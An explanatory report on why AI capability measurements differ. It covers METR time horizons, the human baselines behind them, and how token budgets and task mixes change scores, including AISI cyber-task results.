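The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The trend became steeper because time-horizon estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts a slight change in what it is estimating in exchange for a better suite. The finding that progress is about 20% faster therefore partly reflects METR's choice of tasks.

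Horizon estimates can also change without new tasks or runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Comparing a newer estimate with the January figures above therefore also means comparing results from two versions of the curve-fitting.

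By then, few tasks in the suite were still hard for the models. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires failures as well as successes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

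METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

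Both figures are second-hand. The 3.6 months is shorter than the four months both articles give for the original chart, and longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. The tasks changed in between, so neither difference shows that progress has sped up or slowed down, even if the figures are exact.

Some of the new work is hard to express as a time horizon. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a time horizon of a week on tasks with checkable answers and still do badly on shorter tasks that call for judgement.

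### Horizons in other domains

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examines how much this matters by fitting a similar curve to nine existing benchmarks.

Science questions, competition mathematics and programming gave time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tests where an agent operates websites or a desktop computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. These figures are from 2025 and the horizon lengths are out of date, but a 40- to 100-fold gap between domains is far larger than any change a new version of METR's suite has produced.

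Differences in reasoning ability do not fully explain the gap. On OSWorld, one of the desktop tests, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined. Better tools might lengthen the horizon considerably without any change in the model. However, METR doubts that inaccurate clicks explain the equally poor results on WebArena, a test of web tasks.

Many of the estimates are also rougher than those from METR's own suite. Where a benchmark published only average scores, METR couldn't fit a slope, so it assumed the usual 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the reported average. This shortcut gave estimates within a factor of two of the full method's on METR's own suite, but it made modest differences in score look like large differences in horizon on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a much steeper slope.

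A horizon has no useful meaning on tests where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but we learn very little about the model from it. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope of the curve relating success to length is below 0.25 for more than half the models. At exactly 0.25, the 80% horizon would be 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so small errors in the success rates would produce very large errors in the horizon.

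METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A statement that a system "has a ten-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

### OpenAI's internal research tasks

The benchmarks in METR's study were at least public tests with fixed tasks. OpenAI has published success rates for the work its researchers give to coding agents, and these are much harder to compare with METR's.

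OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents independently completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both the lengths and the success rates are OpenAI's estimates. A separate breakdown by kind of work gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

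If these were METR-style tasks, a model with a 40-hour horizon should have solved nearly all of those in the two-to-four-hour band. With a slope of 0.6, that horizon predicts about 90% success on three-hour tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November 2026, measures the gap at 80% success. His argument compares two lengths:

1. He starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Among the models METR had tested, about five points on this index went with one doubling of the 80% horizon, so he uses the index to project a METR-style horizon for current models.
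2. From OpenAI's internal data, he estimates the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He raises the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, and arrives at 16 minutes.

The projected horizon is nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as the internal one. A similar calculation for Google, with an internal horizon of about nine minutes, gives a 41-fold gap. Naam concludes that the charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do, and that the gap is widening.

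Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the projection. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times 16 minutes. Newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so projecting further is reasonable, but an error of five index points would double or halve the gap.

Time estimates also depend on who does the task. METR's times describe skilled workers who are new to a task. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their systems, this difference in familiarity alone could account for much of the gap.

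The gap also depends on the success rate. With two rates at two lengths, the logistic formula can be solved for h and β. Placing each of OpenAI's bands at its middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these rough results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A 40-hour working week is 18 times the October figure for 50% success, so the gap there is smaller than Naam's. The growth differs even more. The 50% horizon rises 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moves. Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower rests on the 80% line. The calculation uses only two points for each month and stretches the curve far below two hours, so the 80% figures are especially weak. (That one of them matches Naam's is partly luck, since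 his includes an upward adjustment.)

### Is the benchmark wrong, or are the tasks different?

Naam's evidence from OpenAI counts against assuming that a horizon measured on METR's tasks applies to research inside an AI company. It doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. Showing that would require rerunning METR's tasks and getting different success rates, or timing people again and finding that the recorded lengths were wrong. Naam himself says that the charts may be "narrowly correct" as measurements of success on a benchmark.

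There are good reasons to expect the two populations of tasks to differ. Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR had acknowledged. Software can score all of METR's tasks, which rules out much work that needs value judgements. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Real research often has all of these features.

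METR tested whether such features matter by rating its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But the trend over time was similar for the more and less messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness lowers models' performance more than it slows their improvement, though METR's messiest tasks are probably still less messy than everyday work at OpenAI.

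The horizon can be too low for other populations of tasks. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. These projects were unusually well specified.

METR's benchmark ranks models on a defined set of tasks and tracks their progress on those tasks. Witkin therefore goes too far in thinking it is hard to say what we learn of substance from it, but he is right that an hour on METR's scale isn't equivalent to an hour of work in someone's job.

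Differences in the tasks, the people and the scoring are therefore the best explanation of the gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. It would help a lot to time contractors on a sample of OpenAI's internal tasks and score the agents' attempts by METR's rules. If the success rates then matched METR's curve, the way human time was measured and the scoring would explain the gap. If they stayed far below it, OpenAI's tasks would be harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length.

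### How the mix of tasks moves an average

An average success rate is a weighted sum. If wᵢ is the share of tasks of kind i, and pᵢ is the agent's success rate on them, then

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + ...

Suppose a research team uses an agent for the three kinds of work in OpenAI's breakdown, with 60% of tasks in monitoring, 20% in launching and 20% in writing code. The average is

0.6 × 79% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 59%

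Another team gives the same agent 20% monitoring, 20% launching and 60% writing code:

0.2 × 79% + 0.2 × 35% + 0.6 × 25% ≈ 38%

The agent is equally good in both teams, but its score differs by more than 21 points.

If the second team tested a better agent, one that succeeds 5 percentage points more often at every kind of task, its average would be 43%, still about 16 points below the 59% that the weaker agent scored in the first team's evaluation. Someone who saw only the averages would choose the weaker agent.

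The same thing can happen within one company over time. If a team moved from the second mix to the first, its success rate would rise from 38% to 59% with no improvement in the agent. That is nearly as large as the rise from 23% to 46% that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. These mixes are invented and the shift between them is extreme, but OpenAI warns that part of its gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Such changes could also hide some of the improvement, if researchers who trust their agents more hand over harder work. It is therefore hard to tell from such data whether the gap with METR's trend is widening.

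### Comparing like with like

If two evaluations mix tasks differently, researchers can compare success rates on each kind of task, or calculate both averages with the same weights. With equal weights on the three kinds of task, the weaker agent above scores 46% and the better one 51%, so the 5-point lead reappears. The shared weights require results for both agents on every kind of task that has weight, as does Huang's procedure for leaderboards.

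The task groups being compared have to be narrow enough that each contains similar work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates for broad categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Rates for narrower kinds of work range from 25% to 79%. Two companies could both report a rate for "infrastructure" that covers quite different work, so a fair comparison needs matching definitions, tasks of similar length and the same rule for what counts as success.

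Reweighting tasks doesn't make time horizons from two suites comparable, because tasks of the same length may be harder in one suite than in the other. If one model has a horizon of ten hours on METR's suite and another has a horizon of two hours on a company's internal tasks, the first model isn't necessarily better. Comparing horizons across the two suites requires running at least some models on both.

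The ranking of models is much more reliable within a single version of a suite and with the same fit, provided that the gaps are larger than the noise and the time horizons lie within the range the tasks cover. Confidence intervals can overlap even when a gap is real, because the models share much of the uncertainty. The trend is also fairly reliable as a description of progress on those tasks. METR's January update changed the recent doubling time by about a fifth, so a change of that size between two versions may come entirely from the tasks.

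## Different human baselines

Two evaluations of a system can use the same tasks, tools and budget and still lead to different conclusions because their human baselines, the people the system is compared with, are different. A two-hour time horizon depends on who was timed doing the tasks, and a system that "beats experts" did better than the specific people tested, under the conditions of that test.

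### A yardstick or a rival

METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes people, since longer tasks are presumably harder. Other evaluations test whether the system does better than people. Anthropic did this when it compared Claude's answers about biological weapons with those of people with doctorates.

Human baselines have to be consistent across tasks. If everyone METR hired had been twice as fast, every time horizon would be half as long, but the models would keep their order. It would be much worse if fast people had done some of the tasks and slow people the others, because that could change the order.

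For a fair comparison between people and an AI system, the people should belong to the group named in the claim, want to do well, and have the same instructions, tools and time as the system. Their results should also include their failures, with any task they give up on counted as a failure.

METR designed its human baseline to measure how long tasks take people, and it is poorly suited to comparing people's performance with a model's. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people who did METR's baseline tasks. It was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low because some people lacked the expertise for a task, others seemed to get bored or interrupted, and the pay scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task that paid better.

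*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons* compares models with these people anyway. It measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the baseliners, which is where the two success curves cross. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Some of that speed comes from the measure itself. Write h and β for the 50% horizon and slope of a success curve, with A for the model and H for the humans. The curves cross at the length t where

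log₂ t = (β_A × log₂ h_A − β_H × log₂ h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

Each doubling of the model's horizon moves the crossing by β_A/(β_A − β_H) doublings. If the slopes are 0.6 for the model (β_A) and 0.4 for people (β_H), the crossing moves three doublings each time the model's horizon doubles.

The crossing also depends heavily on the human curve. Suppose the model's horizon is 120 minutes and the human horizon is 90 minutes. With the slopes above, the curves cross at about three and a half hours, but if the human slope is 0.5, they cross at more than eight hours. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the crossing measure's author acknowledges that its horizons are quite sensitive to the baseline. A stronger baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026. The author still thinks METR's fixed success rates probably understate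 progress.

### The choices behind a human time

METR's original suite drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The table lists METR's main choices in collecting and using these attempts. Kwa and colleagues describe most of these choices, and a January note by one of their paper's main authors discusses several alternatives (METR, 2026).

| Choice | What METR did | Likely effect of choosing differently |
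|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Hired professionals with about five years' experience on average | Top engineers, such as staff at AI companies, would be faster |
| Familiarity | Used people who were new to the material | People who know the material would be much faster |
| Pay | Paid by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed | Unclear |
| AI tools | Restricted them on HCAST, allowed them on RE-Bench | Allowing them would probably shorten times or raise scores |
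| Time limit | Paid for up to eight hours per task | A longer limit would let slower successes count, so times would rise |
| Failed attempts | Left them out | Counting them would lengthen times |
| Averaging | Took the geometric mean of successful times | The arithmetic mean would be about 25% longer |
| Missing times | Used estimates | Unknown |

Familiarity with the code can affect a human baseline more than the other differences do. In METR's test on its own code, a maintainer fixed one bug in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. The AI agents' success rates on these tasks were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore seems to describe two hours of work by a capable newcomer. Someone who knew the code might need only 7 to 24 minutes, since METR found that maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. METR tested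 only a handful of tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Some of the recorded time has little to do with a task's difficulty. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For its shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR instead timed its own employees in a custom web app that stopped the timer as soon as they chose an answer.

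METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 suite, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all tasks have times estimated by an expert. METR's human baseline thus comes from employees for tasks that take seconds, contractors for tasks that take minutes or hours, and mostly estimates for tasks that take longer than a working day.

These estimates may be rough. In a forum comment, Barry, who has done statistical work for METR, recalls hearing that only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, among tasks for which METR had both. If this second-hand figure is right, a task estimated at 15 hours could easily take 5 hours or 45. METR's November 2026 update, which has much longer tasks, probably relies on estimates even more.

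### What uncertain human times do to the results

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an earlier reanalysis, made the same assumption and warned that its margins of error were too narrow as a result.

In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times when estimating the models' horizons and the doubling time. That uncertainty comes from having few attempts per task, ignoring failed attempts, and using rough estimates for tasks that nobody completed. The confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Both effects are small compared with the 2.3-fold shift that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would cause. No variation changed the doubling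 time by as much as 10%.

ErnestScribbler says that AI wrote practically all of the code. The code is public, so others can check it.

Counting failed human attempts raises models' time horizons because it raises the estimate of how long tasks take people. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after five. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.4 hours. The third person would have needed more than five hours, so counting that attempt as exactly five gives a minimum estimate of 3.1 hours. A model that can do this task is then credited with a task of at least 3.1 hours instead of 2.4. This correction is only right if the third person failed because the task was hard. If they quit to earn more elsewhere, it may overestimate the task's length.

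The factor of 2.3 makes individual horizons very uncertain. A two-hour horizon could become 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. The doubling time hardly changes, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

An error that varies with task length does not cancel out of the doubling time. Suppose one model has a horizon of 30 minutes and another, released 16 months later, has a horizon of eight hours. The horizon has doubled four times, or once every four months. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the second model's recorded horizon would be four hours. That would be three doublings, or one every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

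METR argues in its January note that even errors that vary with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. That range covers about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at one end relative to the other would change the trend by only about 8%.

The same error distorts a shorter trend more. Only 6.5 doublings separate GPT-4's 3.5 minutes from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, so a twofold error between them would change the result by about 15%. METR also reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longer tasks have no measured times, a systematic error in the estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

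There are reasons to suspect this kind of error. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that METR let people drop tasks when they were making no progress, and in effect mostly cut them off at eight hours. If a task takes a typical person eight hours, the cut-off removes the slower half of people, so the average covers only the faster half. The cut-off hardly affects a one-hour task. Kwa and colleagues agree that their lengths for long tasks are probably too low, since people often completed those tasks less than half the time. They conclude that METR may be underestimating the pace of progress.

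### Witkin's objection to the sample

Witkin thinks the human times are the most serious weakness in METR's work. METR recruited its engineers for HCAST mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, it used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalize from so few people, all from one network, to software engineers as a whole. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by taking longer.

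The January note addresses many of these points without naming Witkin. It acknowledges that top engineers would be faster and that METR made judgement calls, but says consistency mattered most. It also says that when METR tested the effect of random noise in the human times, the results changed little.

The small number of people per task is less of a problem than it looks. If individuals typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the average of three people will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6. But these errors go in both directions, and over 100 tasks, independent errors of this size would average out to about 5%. (The error in a model's horizon would be larger, because the horizon depends mostly on tasks of about that length.)

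Recruiting from one network could make the whole sample unusually fast or slow, and adding more tasks would not correct that. Witkin is therefore right that METR's hours shouldn't be taken as those of a typical software engineer. The objection is weaker against the trend, because such a bias would distort the trend only if it varied with task length.

The pay scheme rewarded speed as well as time spent. By Witkin's own account, METR paid $50 to $100 an hour plus two bonuses. People who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest person also got their full rate multiplied by that time. On a task averaging four hours, someone on $100 an hour would get $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. Working an extra hour would earn them $100 but might lose them the $400.

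Slow work would make the recorded times too long. The early quitting that Kwa and colleagues describe would make them too short, because it removes attempts that might have succeeded after a long time. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### When the winner depends on the time allowed

Time limits matter even more when an evaluation compares agents with humans. In METR's 2024 RE-Bench study, agents outperformed human experts when each had two hours, but the experts did better when each had thirty-two hours.

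RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. The problems have no fixed endpoint, so both AI agents and human experts can keep improving their scores. The agents improved quickly and then slowed down, while the experts started slowly but gained more from additional time. Which group scored higher therefore depended on how much time they had.

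Kwa and colleagues say that each person had a fixed limit of eight hours, so the thirty-two-hour budget has to combine several attempts. Someone who spent thirty-two hours on a single attempt could do better or worse. The human experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The study's agents are long out of date, so its results are little guide to whether agents or experts would do better today, but a current claim that agents beat experts still needs to state a time limit.

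### Putting both sides in dollars

An hour of an agent's time and an hour of a person's time cost very different amounts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, METR's 2026 attempt to put both on one scale. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and the person at larger ones. The costs include human labour, running the AI and the computing power for experiments.

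METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each one-percent speed-up, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour.

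Six AI models then worked on a highly optimized version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%.

The estimate of human cost is the weakest part of the expenditure horizon. If an agent stalls at a 1.3% speed-up, its horizon is 1.3 times the assumed human cost per percent of speed-up. At $2,500 per percent, that is about $3,300. If METR had assumed a wage of $300 an hour, the same agent's horizon would be about $6,500. METR stresses that its estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

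One contest is also a narrow basis for conclusions about AI research. People had already found the easier improvements by the time METR's agents started, so the agents might have looked better from an earlier starting point. Newer models have since come out. METR also compared people with agents working alone, whereas researchers normally use AI as a tool. A person who knows when to hand work to an agent could beat both, although The Decoder notes that in some of METR's earlier work, people with AI did worse than people alone.

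The expenditure horizon is more useful than saying only that AI "beats" or "loses to" researchers, because it gives the budget at which the winner changes. But two expenditure horizons are comparable only if the testers used the same task, starting point and prices.

### When "better than experts" means the same thing

To compare two reports that make this claim, readers need to know how each tested its experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists what developers should disclose: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, their scores, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and give another point of reference.

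*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

"Better than experts" can mean the same thing in two reports if both used the same tasks and scoring rule, and their experts had similar qualifications and familiarity with the material. The reports must also match in the time, money and tools they allowed the experts and the AI systems, and in how they handled people who gave up. The experts can be different people if there are enough of them to keep chance differences small.

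The human baseline in both reports also has to be the same statistic, such as the average or the top score. Suppose ten experts average 60% on a test and the best scores 80%. A system that scores 70% is better than the average expert and worse than the best one. The same result could therefore appear as "outperforms experts" in one report and "falls short of expert performance" in another.

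## Different time and token budgets

Testers limit the tokens, time, money or turns an agent may use, and these limits make up its budget. Some limit is necessary, because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise run up costs indefinitely. But the same model can get very different scores under different budgets. The ranking of two AI systems can also depend on the budget, just as the ranking of AI agents and human experts did on RE-Bench, where the agents won when both had two hours and lost when both had thirty-two.

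Readers often can't find out what limits an evaluation used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 system cards, leaderboards and other publications that report scores on seven tests. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

### What a failure at the limit means

When an agent runs out of tokens, testers normally mark the task as failed, but they have learned only that the agent didn't succeed within the limit. It might have succeeded with a few more tokens, or never. Statisticians call this a censored observation, meaning that the run ended before testers could see whether the agent would succeed.

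Write K for the number of tokens a run would need to succeed, with K infinite if it would never succeed. Under a limit of L tokens, testers observe K only if it is at most L. Otherwise they learn only that K is greater than L. The success rate is therefore an estimate of

P(K ≤ L)

and it changes with L even if nothing else does.

If testers record how much time and how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, they can work out what the score would have been under any lower limit. A run that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a success at 50 million and a failure at 10 million. Testers can therefore rescore a test with a high limit to match one with a lower limit, but they can't do the reverse, because the test with the lower limit ended before any later successes could happen. This assumes that the agent works the same way under both limits. An agent that can see its remaining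 budget might pace itself differently.

### How much a larger budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used one simple harness for five tests and allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted each task ten times, five times with feedback after each answer on whether it was right and five times without.

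The models could keep submitting new answers, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the harness had the model summarise the earlier part and carry on. A separate AI judge ended a run if the model kept giving the same answer.

The table compares the scores at these budgets with what the same runs would have scored at the largest budget that published tests typically use. The last column covers only the runs in which the model learned whether it was right, because those runs stopped as soon as it succeeded.

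| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Failed runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 8% |
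| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | under 1% |

On the medical test, the performance of all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, test its work and revise it. A model answering a medical question has less to check its work against than an agent writing code, which can run the code to see whether it works. The researchers don't rule out that extra tokens would help more with a different harness.

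Larger token budgets raised scores on the two software tests only slightly, for different reasons. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all the failed runs ended because the model was repeating itself, so more tokens would probably not have helped in this set-up. On TerminalBench, the gain was small mainly because the budget less than doubled. The limit cut off 39% of the failed runs, and all six models were still improving at that point.

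The size of the gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two software tests by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. This is compatible with the tiny gains in the table if most of the improvement comes before the typical budget runs out. The published limits for TerminalBench correspond to 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, so two published scores can have very different budgets within the range where the budget matters most.

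Hacking tasks needed even larger budgets. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much higher token limits. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model in the test could solve these tasks.

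Longer tasks tend to need more tokens. AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each task and compared them with the time the task takes people. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. In both sets, the relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

An agent would therefore need five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes people ten times as long. The exponent is only rough. AISI also gives rounded examples (thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's), which rise faster than the formula predicts. It describes the full analysis as forthcoming. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved. If some of those need more tokens than anyone allowed, the true relationship could be steeper.

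If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed token limit lowers some parts of a score more than others because it cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks that matter most for safety.

### The gap between two models depends on the budget

In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. Over the range where this holds, a model's score at a budget of B million tokens is

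S(B) = a + b × log₂ B

where a is its score at one million tokens and b is the number of points it gains per doubling. The gap between models 1 and 2 is then

S₁(B) − S₂(B) = (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) × log₂ B

The gap stays the same at every budget only if both models gain equally from each doubling.

Suppose an older model scores 26% at one million tokens and gains 3 percentage points each time the token budget doubles, while a newer one scores 20% and gains 6. The older model leads by 6 points at one million tokens, the two are level at 4 million, and the newer model leads by 12 points at 64 million, 56% to 44%. All three results are correct, so if testers publish only one, their choice of budget in effect determines how the models rank.

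Newer models often gain more from extra tokens, but not on every test. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained per tenfold increase in budget, once it had begun to solve tasks, and compared this with the model's release date. On the hacking tasks, the rank correlation was 0.94, meaning that the models ranked by gain were almost in order of release. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on the other two tests. Each correlation except the one for the hacking tasks is based on just six models.

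The newer models did better on average, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved tasks more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six tests analysed. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

A small fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is. If a developer tests an old and a new model with the same small budget, the comparison is fair at that budget, but the new model may be much further ahead for an attacker with a larger one.

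### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

AISI calculates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, using estimates of how long each task takes an expert. It focuses on the 80% horizon and normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that AISI keeps the limit low so that results stay comparable over time and models fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon.

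AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens as well as at 2.5 million. With the larger budget, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. If one report gave the first model's horizon at 50 million tokens and another gave the leading models' horizon at 2.5 million, the weaker model would seem more capable, with a horizon about twice as long.

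The 4-hour estimate is more reliable than the 14-hour one because it lies within the range of AISI's tasks. The longest task takes 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours has to come from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six every time with just 2.5 million tokens. In May, AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate".

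The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Its earlier estimate, at the lower budget, was that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A trend 60% steeper than that would double about every 2.9 months. (The two figures cover different periods, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

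AISI pointed out in May that its doubling times were close to the 4.2 months it had calculated from METR's software results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AISI would have found shorter doubling times with a higher token limit.

### Several attempts or one long one

Testers can also spend a larger budget on more attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Applying this formula to a model's average score over many tasks can give a badly wrong estimate, because the result depends on how success rates vary between tasks. Suppose two models both average 50% on single attempts. One has a 50% chance on every task, while the other always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. With five attempts per task, the first model's expected score rises to 97% and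 the second's stays at 50%.

Extra attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts a failed answer with probability q, the chance of at least one false success in k failed attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. McFadyen and colleagues estimated q at 0.05% for their judge on Humanity's Last Exam, so the chance of a false success is at most 0.5% in ten attempts and 4.9% in a hundred. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed answers, the chance would be 18% in ten failed attempts.

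More attempts usually cost more, so a fair comparison between one long run and several short ones has to hold the total budget fixed. If p(B) is the chance of success with B tokens, splitting the budget into k equal runs gives

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

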